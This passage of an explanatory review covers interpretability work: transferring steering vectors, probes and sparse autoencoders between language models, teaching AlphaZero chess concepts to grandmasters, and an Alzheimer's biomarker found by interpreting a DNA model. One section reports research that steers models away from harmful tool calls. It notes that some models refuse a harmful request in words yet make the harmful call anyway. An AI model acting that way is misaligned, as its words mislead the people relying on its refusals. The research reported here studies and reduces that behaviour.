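$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If polite texts average $(2, 1)$ in model A and rude ones average $(1, 0.5)$, A's politeness vector is the difference, $(1, 0.5)$, and $W$ turns it into $(-1, 1)$. The averages in model B would be $(3, 3)$ and $(4, 2)$, which also differ by $(-1, 1)$. Adding A's vector to B without applying $W$ would make B slightly ruder, because the dot product of $(1, 0.5)$ and B's politeness vector, $(-1, 1)$, is $-0.5$.

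Real activations have thousands of entries, and no linear map fits them exactly. Minimising the total error favours directions along which activations vary a lot in the recorded texts, so the map may be poor for a concept that rarely appears in those texts. Researchers also have to decide which layers of the two models to match.

### Steering a larger model from the same family

Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues tested this approach in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's group mainly used a non-linear network as the map and trained it on the data used to produce the steering vectors. Oozeer's group had mixed or negative results with linear maps. Two other groups had more success with linear maps fitted to general text.

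In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps in both directions between the activations of a smaller and a larger model from the same family. They first checked how much information the maps preserved by running text through the early layers of one model, mapping the activations, and finishing in the later layers of the other. Going from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium gave a loss of 3.08, about the same as GPT-2 Small alone (3.07) but worse than GPT-2 Medium alone (2.77). Going from Gemma 2 2B to 9B gave a loss of 3.28, much worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

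They then made steering vectors that cause a Gemma model to answer in another European language, each from 100 pairs of translated passages. They tested the vectors on 163 prompts that did not ask for any particular language. On average, the transferred vectors made the other model switch language, but the results varied sharply by language. For some languages, a transferred vector worked about as well as one made in the target model, while for others it hardly worked at all. More common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results. A user who wants French can also ask for it, and prompting had already worked better than steering in *AxBench*.

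Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M and applied them, without retraining, to mapped activations from Pythia 160M. Across eight classification tasks, the transferred probes were, on average, about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model.

Multiplying an SAE's weights by the two maps moves the whole SAE in the same way. The moved SAE was much worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because it could detect and write features in only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. But it was a good starting point for further training. In the Pythia pair, starting from it took 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch to explain about 90% of the variation in the activations, even including the computation for fitting the map. This is a clear gain in training an interpretability tool, but it does not improve the language model.

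In the GPT-2 pair, features for sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly to represent more specific meanings, which features transferred from a smaller model could not capture.

Bello and colleagues used vectors from Gemma 2 2B to steer the 9B model on multiple-choice tests, and measured how strongly the model preferred one answer to each question. These preferences correlated highly with those from steering with the 9B model's own vectors, so they concluded that the transferred vectors were comparably effective. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sets of preferences came from the same model answering the same questions and would correlate even if neither set of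 vectors had any effect. The group's examples of steered text are more direct evidence. In one, a vector from the 2B model made the 9B model write about dogs.

### Reducing unsafe tool calls

Transferring a vector is more useful when it is hard to find one in the target model itself. Language models act on the world through tool calls, which are structured requests to, for example, query a database or change a setting. A model sometimes refuses a harmful request in words but makes the harmful call anyway. Researchers can look for the direction in its activations that goes with such calls, but they need many examples, which well-behaved models rarely produce.

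Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found this direction in smaller models and mapped it into larger ones from the same families, using linear maps fitted only on harmless inputs. They steered the larger models away from unsafe calls and tested them on requests involving discrimination, invasion of privacy, deception and manipulation. The share of responses with an unsafe call fell by 35 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B and by 8 points in a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model. Scores on ordinary tool use changed by less than 3 points in any of their experiments, and random directions had almost no effect. They could not test for a reduction in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model because it made no relevant calls on the set they used to choose the steering strength.

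The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on which language model judges whether each call was unsafe. When Bonás and colleagues tried different judges, the reduction in the Llama model ranged from 12 to 39 points. In a test of the opposite effect, also on the Llama model, a direction made from shuffled labels changed behaviour more than the transferred direction did, so some of the effect may not depend on having found the right direction.

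Transferred directions were not consistently better than directions found in the larger model itself. The method also still required giving the larger model some harmful requests, because Bonás and colleagues used its responses to choose the steering strength. They measured the reductions with prompts that did not tell the model to refuse unethical requests, so it is unclear whether adding that instruction would have worked just as well.

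### Models from different families

Bello and colleagues left transfer between model families as an open question, partly because different families split text into different tokens. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) tested it on all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded activations only at the last token of each prompt, because only the activations there can depend on the whole prompt.

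Earlier methods usually pair layers by relative depth, so the middle layer of one model is matched with the middle layer of the other. Sudakov and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict the activations at each layer of the target model from a weighted mixture of source layers, with weights that depend on the prompt. They counted a prediction as successful if it was closer to the target model's activation for the same prompt than to its activation for any other test prompt. When mapping from smaller to larger models, their method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the same network with layers paired by depth. The advantage was largest between model families, which suggests that pairing layers by depth works less well there. Pairs that included the Gemma model gave the worst results.

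Sudakov and colleagues also transferred a probe that detects false answers to trivia questions. Its AUC averaged between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on the models' relative sizes, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 when the researchers paired layers by depth. The large improvement in matching activations made the probe only slightly better, and it remained too inaccurate for most purposes.

### A model and its fine-tuned descendants

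Features and steering vectors should transfer more easily between a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a chat model fine-tuned from it. Fine-tuning usually changes the base model's weights only a little, so both models should store most features in the same directions, and transfer should not need a map between them.

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this on three pairs of base and chat models. They trained one SAE on each model, then replaced the activations in a middle layer of the chat model with an SAE's reconstruction of them and measured the model's loss on ordinary text. A good SAE should raise the loss very little. The last column shows the result of setting the activations to zero instead.

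| Chat model | No SAE | SAE from chat model | SAE from base model | Activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.80 | 10.37 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 2.99 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 12.99 |
| Gemma 1 2B | 3.13 | 3.19 | 10.12 | 12.45 |

The base model's SAE worked about as well on the chat model as the chat model's own SAE in Mistral, and better in Qwen. It failed almost completely in Gemma, where fine-tuning had changed the weights more than usual. Comparing the two models' weights might therefore show in advance that an SAE will not transfer.

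These figures exclude tokens with extremely large activations, which the transferred SAEs could not reconstruct. Fewer than 1% of tokens are of this kind, and most are start markers and line breaks. To fix this in Mistral, Kissane and colleagues trained the base model's SAE further on 5 million tokens from the chat model. It then explained 65% of the variation in the activations, including the outliers, compared with 69% for a new SAE trained on 800 million tokens.

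Average loss on ordinary text is a lenient test. Google DeepMind's SAEs, for example, detected harmful requests noticeably better after fine-tuning on chat data.

Individual mechanisms can also survive fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which a model reads the contents of seven boxes and then says what is in one of them. Llama 7B was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned to be better at arithmetic were right 82% of the time, although their fine-tuning didn't involve boxes.

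Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the original model that tracks the position of the correct object and then retrieves its name. With all other heads' outputs replaced by their averages, this circuit scored 66% in the original model and 72% to 73% in the two arithmetic models. The heads played the same roles in all three models. The arithmetic models' own circuits were larger, with about 175 heads, including most of the original 72.

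To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers copied activations from the arithmetic models into the original model while both read the same text. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the object's name raised the original model's accuracy to that of the arithmetic models. This worked without a map between the models, which is strong evidence that they still used compatible coordinates. But these heads carry the answer, so copying their output may simply have given the original model the other model's answer. Copying the output of the heads that carry only the object's position helped less, though still substantially, and is better evidence that fine-tuning improved an earlier step.

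The reward probes that Prasad and colleagues trained on Gemma are a similar case, since they still worked on its activations after reinforcement learning.

### Steering a base model to reason

Reasoning models write out long solutions before answering and do much better than base models at mathematics. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a base model already has the necessary skills and just doesn't know when to use them. They studied nine pairs of a reasoning model and its base model.

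They first trained an SAE on each reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. The SAE had only 5 to 15 dictionary entries, each representing a kind of reasoning step, such as breaking down a problem or doing a calculation. For each kind of step, they trained a steering vector to make the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's next token wherever the two would otherwise disagree. A small network learned how strongly to apply each vector.

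To solve a new problem, both models read the text written so far. If they predict the same next token, the system writes it. If they disagree, the SAE uses the reasoning model's activations to identify the kind of step, and the corresponding vector steers the base model, which then chooses the token. Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered base} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}.$$

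The table gives results for seven of the pairs on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. The R1-Distill models learned by imitating solutions from a stronger model, and QwQ-32B learned by both methods.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base accuracy | Steered base | Reasoning model's accuracy | Recovery | Tokens steered |
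|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23.4% |
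| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 22.7% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the ORZ models but about 11% for the others. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may be worse at capturing what imitation teaches. The smallest ORZ models, which had smaller gaps to recover, also raised the 76% average considerably. For the two largest, steering recovered between 49% and 60% of the gap on the harder benchmarks.

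Tests on the 1.5B and 32B ORZ pairs showed that the choice of vector matters. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the benchmarks. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced the recovery to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made both models perform worse than they did without steering.

The base model still depended heavily on the reasoning model, which wrote the solutions used to train the vectors. The reasoning model also had to run alongside the base model on every problem, to show where the two disagreed and which kind of step should come next. The combined system therefore needs more computation than the reasoning model alone, and it is usually less accurate, but it is useful as an experiment on what models learn from training.

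Some of the recovered gap may also be due to a weak prompt. The base models received only the question, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. With the bare prompt, Qwen2.5-32B scored about 69% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 77% for the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, so the prompt probably did not bring out all of the larger model's ability. Venhoff and colleagues chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning would come from the steering, but their results don't show how much a good prompt would have recovered. They also cite a 2025 result in which fine-tuning a very small set of added weights recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance, and a model changed in this way can run by itself.

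### Networks that differ only in their random start

If separately trained models share features, those features should be easiest to find in models with the same design and training data. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and, for every neuron in one model, found the neuron in each of the others whose activity correlated with it most. They then subtracted the correlation they would expect if the other models' neurons were random mixtures.

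Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (1.3%) had a remaining correlation above 0.5, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. These shared neurons usually had a clear meaning, such as responding to a particular letter or to medical text. Others had a clear function, such as switching off an attention head by making it attend to the first token. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that removing shared neurons significantly increased the model's loss.

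The low percentage does not rule out a good linear map. If each neuron in model B were an equal mixture of 100 independent neurons in model A, no neuron in A would have a correlation above 0.1 with any neuron in B, but a linear map could still convert A's activations into B's perfectly. Still, the result means a researcher who explains a neuron in one model will usually not find its counterpart in another.

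SAE features do not depend on individual neurons, but they can vary between SAEs trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B with different random initializations. With dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, only 30% of the features appeared in both SAEs. A feature that does not reappear in a second SAE for the same model is a poor candidate for transfer to a different model.

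Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that do reappear carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare details of wording. Even these seem to reflect small groups of directions that recur in every SAE, though each SAE divides them up differently. Small SAEs are also more stable. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained a 15-feature SAE from five random starts, 93% of its features matched on average.

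### When similar directions have different effects

A transferred vector can work even if its cosine similarity to the target model's own vector is fairly low. This common measure is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) mapped emotion vectors between models that process both images and text. The mapped vectors changed the target model's responses even when they matched its own emotion vectors only modestly. Maps fitted to 3,000 general photographs also worked, although mapping did not improve the results for every pair of models.

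A high cosine similarity between steering vectors does not guarantee an effect either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared steering vectors made from different data sets in one model, Qwen3.5 9B. Their cosines ranged from 0.30 to 0.64, far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but steering with them did not change the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues' probes transferred more dependably than their language vectors, possibly because a probe only has to detect information that is present, while a steering vector has to move the activations in a direction that later layers use.

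Making a new vector in each model avoids errors in the map, but the vector may still not work. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used the same procedure to build vectors for 12 simple tasks in each of six models. Vectors for putting verbs into the past tense worked in all six, with 82% to 98% accuracy. Vectors for naming a word's category, such as "animal" for "dog", were 90% accurate in a Gemma base model and 9% accurate in a Llama one. The vectors tended to work best on tasks that a model could do fairly well without steering.

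## Teaching people what a model has learned

A matrix can map a steering vector from one network to another, but people have to learn from words or examples. A few researchers have tried to turn what a model has learned into something people can use, which is the purpose of interpretability that Bau values most. The best-known attempt is in chess, where programs have long been better than the best humans.

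AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that its network had still developed many human chess concepts. Some of the same researchers then looked for concepts that humans lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted such concepts and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

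### Finding a concept in two lines of play

AlphaZero combines a network with a search. The network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. The search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations and picks the most favourable one. The continuations it explores form a tree of lines of play, some better than others, all from the same position.

Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept is a direction in the network's activations, and that a good plan often works by increasing some concept, such as the activity of the player's pieces. The activations should then point further in that direction along the chosen line than along a worse one. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the good and the worse line, they look for the vector $v$ that solves

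$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t \le T.$$

Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, sets most of them to zero. The all-zero vector also satisfies the condition as written, so the calculation needs a minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose this minimum is 1, the good line produces the activations $(2,1,0)$ and $(3,1,1)$, and the worse line produces $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,2,1)$. The smallest solution is $v = (1,0,0)$, so the concept depends only on the first activation.

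Some plans aim to avoid something, such as losing a piece, and for these the inequality is reversed. The researchers ignored pairs of lines to which AlphaZero gave similar ratings. To rule out more of the possible vectors, they also added worse lines that branch off from the good one later. But one of the layers they studied has 16,384 activations, and a single starting position supplies far fewer constraints, so many vectors will fit. Some of them will describe only that position or an idea that every strong player knows.

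### Choosing concepts that are new and teachable

Schut and colleagues looked for advanced ideas in positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other.

They then tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. For each one, they collected positions in which the same vector satisfied the inequalities, which suggested that the same idea motivated AlphaZero's plan. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to copy the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

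Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of concept positions, a student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But students taught with concept positions also improved more on random positions than students taught with random ones, so some of the benefit was not specific to the concept. The selected positions may simply have been more instructive.

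The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions in each set of activations, $u_i^{\text{human}}$ and $u_i^{\text{AZ}}$. They then compared how well $k$ directions from each set could reconstruct the concept:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\|^2.$$

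They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every $k$ they tried, meaning that AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. From 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty test is lenient because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games, and directions from those games should fit them better than directions from human games. The test also measures what appears in human games, which may differ from what humans know, because a grandmaster can understand an idea that rarely comes up in play.

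### The experiment with grandmasters

The four players all held or had held world championship titles. Each one studied three or four concepts, with a different set for each player, in three phases:

1. The player solved about four puzzles per concept, without help.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, now with AlphaZero's best lines.
3. The player solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random. They never named or described a concept, so the players had to work out what the examples had in common. In one puzzle, the player developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the player had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen and come out ahead. The player solved none of the four puzzles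 on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

| Player | Before teaching | After teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, but calculating it from the counts gives 9. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The players called the ideas "clever" and "not natural".

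### Practice, easier puzzles and chance

Schut and colleagues used a comparison group for the network students but describe none for the grandmasters. The grandmasters may have improved just because the second phase showed them what kind of answer to expect. After twelve puzzles in which the obvious move was often wrong, a strong player will look for a less obvious one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that it should affect players at this level less, because they routinely look for non-obvious ideas. That is plausible, but the first player's score of 0 out of 12 suggests that he could still learn what kind of move the puzzles required.

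For comparison, a second group could have studied as many surprising AlphaZero moves chosen without concept vectors. World champions are hard to recruit, but the researchers could also have tested each of the same four players on some concepts that the lesson left out. If scores on those had risen just as much, the players would have learned to expect unusual moves instead of learning the particular concepts. The earlier result with random positions makes this a serious possibility.

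The new puzzles may also have been easier. Random allocation makes the two sets equally hard on average, but one or two easy puzzles can produce the whole gain when there are only four per concept. Schut and colleagues list varying difficulty among the possible confounders, along with overthinking, which could have lowered some scores.

Chance is harder to rule out than the paper implies. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and calls this statistically significant. However, scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, and such results can't give a standard error below about 0.32. If the error were that small, the gain would still be more than twice as large, so it is unlikely to be pure luck. A cruder test gives weaker evidence, because even if rises and falls were equally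 likely, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would rise 5.5% of the time. Both calculations also treat the concepts as independent, although each player supplied several. Schut and colleagues say that the experiment should be seen only as a proof of concept.

The scores also measure how often the players chose AlphaZero's move, and nobody measured whether they later won more games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, discusses puzzles in which AlphaZero's move was not the only good one or was a poor choice in practice. A plan that requires fifteen exact moves may be best for a program but too risky for a person with ten minutes left on the clock.

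Orgad and colleagues place this experiment among the most concrete and best-validated results of interpretability. This seems generous, because although the concepts passed a controlled test on networks, the claim about human learning depends on four players without a control group. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with other players, and it included no comparison with the usual way of learning from a chess program, which is to study its games and analyze particular positions with it.

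### A sign of Alzheimer's disease in DNA fragments

Chess concepts are hard to put into words, but checking them is fairly easy because the rules are known and a program can play out the position. A medical finding may be very hard to confirm, even if it is simple to state. Goodfire, whose chief scientist McGrath also took part in the chess research, studied such a case with Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models for neuroscience.

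Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Some of this DNA carries methyl groups, chemical marks that help control which genes are active and that differ between types of cell. Prima Mente trained its 7-billion-parameter model, Pleiades, on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing one letter of DNA or one methyl group. The company added a classifier that combines the model's activations for many DNA fragments from one person to predict whether they have Alzheimer's disease. It trained the classifier on data from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease. The patients and the healthy people were similar in age and sex.

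Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes how the two companies looked for the signal behind these predictions. The researchers could use probes to recover both methylation and fragment length from the activations, but this did not show which one the classifier used. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each of its features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

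They had expected methylation to matter most, since earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's disease. Fragment length was already used to detect cancer but had no established link to Alzheimer's. It does have a biological meaning, because DNA in a cell is wound around protein spools and enzymes tend to cut between them. About 147 letters fit around one spool, or 167 with the stretch that leads to the next, so an unusual number of shorter pieces can indicate that cells are packing or breaking down their DNA differently. The model's activations also changed distinctively around these two lengths.

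### A simpler classifier

If fragment length is what matters, a much simpler method should work without Pleiades. The researchers calculated seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of fragments shorter than 147 letters, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate features. They selected features on each of 100 random resamples of the 81 people, kept the 11 chosen at least 90 times, and used those in a logistic regression.

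They applied the same procedure to methylation and to the estimated share of DNA from different cell types, then tested every classifier on 25 people from a separate group called OPTIMA. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each result.

| Features in the classifier | AUC on 25 new people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
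| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three on its own, but the intervals overlap a lot. If 12 of the 25 people had the disease, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 0.08. The result is reasonable evidence that fragment length carries some signal in this group, but much weaker evidence that it is a better sign than methylation.

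Goodfire describes the simple classifier as a distillation of Pleiades, but the classifier learned from the patients' data, not from Pleiades' predictions. The idea to try fragment length, along with some of the length ranges, came from interpreting Pleiades. An analyst who knew the cancer research could have tested all three kinds of feature and reached the same ranking without a 7-billion-parameter model. Goodfire claims only that interpretability can help researchers decide which of many hypotheses to test first. Nobody has measured how much time it saved.

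### From a fact about the model to a fact about the disease

Meng and colleagues could test their explanation on the model itself by editing a fact, and Merullo and colleagues could do so by redirecting an attention head. The SAE supports the claim that this classifier relies on fragment length, but to use length as a biomarker, doctors need to know whether Alzheimer's disease changes it. The explanation of the model could be correct even if the classifier relies on length for another reason.

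The handling of blood samples could provide such a reason. Suppose that 80% of the patients' samples, but only 20% of the healthy people's, waited overnight before a laboratory processed them. Blood cells that burst in the tube would release extra DNA and change the mix of fragment lengths. A classifier that only detected the delay would have an AUC of 0.80, and an SAE would correctly show that the classifier uses fragment length. It would be wrong to take this as a discovery about the brain. At a hospital where delays were unrelated to the diagnosis, the AUC would fall to 0.50.

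This example is invented, but Goodfire raises the same general problem. It warns that fragment length may track real pathology or may only correlate with something in how the data were collected. As one precaution, the researchers replaced each measurement with its rank among the same person's regions, so a delay that lengthened every fragment equally would have no effect. A delay that affected some regions more than others could still mislead the classifier.

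The OPTIMA result is the best evidence against an artefact, because that group differed in age, in method of diagnosis and possibly in how its samples were collected and sequenced. An artefact of the first study should not help the classifier there unless both studies shared it. The researchers also tried the classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where its AUC was 0.51, close to chance. They take this as a sign that it detects Alzheimer's disease specifically and not brain degeneration in general. The failure could also mean that the classifier does not work on data from that source. Testing it on a few Alzheimer's patients from the same data set would have helped to rule this out.

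Chess programs can also play well for reasons that teach people little. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Probes detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers might contain ideas that humans have missed, but the researchers also note that the network's rating drops from 2750 in ordinary chess to nearly amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Much of its strength therefore seems to depend on familiarity with standard positions, and a concept found in such a network might be useless elsewhere.

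### Confirmation so far

Larger tests of the Alzheimer's finding were under way when Goodfire published it. On a later page, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, Goodfire describes the biomarkers as "currently undergoing experimental validation" and promises a publication. By June 2026, Goodfire's list of research included newer work on genetic variants but no follow-up on Alzheimer's disease, and no laboratory or clinical confirmation appears to have come out.

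Ordinary blood tests have improved quickly. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026) reports that the US regulator had cleared none of these tests before May 2025 and four by September 2026. The first measures two proteins linked to the disease. In a real-world study described in the Alzheimer’s Association's *Alzheimer’s Blood Test Could Bring Highly Accurate Diagnosis Into Everyday Clinical Care* (2026), both specialists and family doctors made the right diagnosis about 90% of the time after seeing blood test results. That figure can't be compared directly with an AUC of 0.78 from different patients, but a new biomarker now has to add something to tests that already work well.

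Fragment length might do so in combination with proteins. The trade publication GEN reports that the full Pleiades model detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with 89% success, and with 97% when Prima Mente added protein markers. It does not give the success rate of the protein markers alone, so it is unclear how much Pleiades contributed to the 97%. The full model is also in SANDBOX, a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. A good result would support using Pleiades for diagnosis, but it would not by itself confirm the explanation. To do that, researchers would need to test the 11 length features on many new patients whose samples were all handled in the same way, and then find out whether the disease causes the difference.
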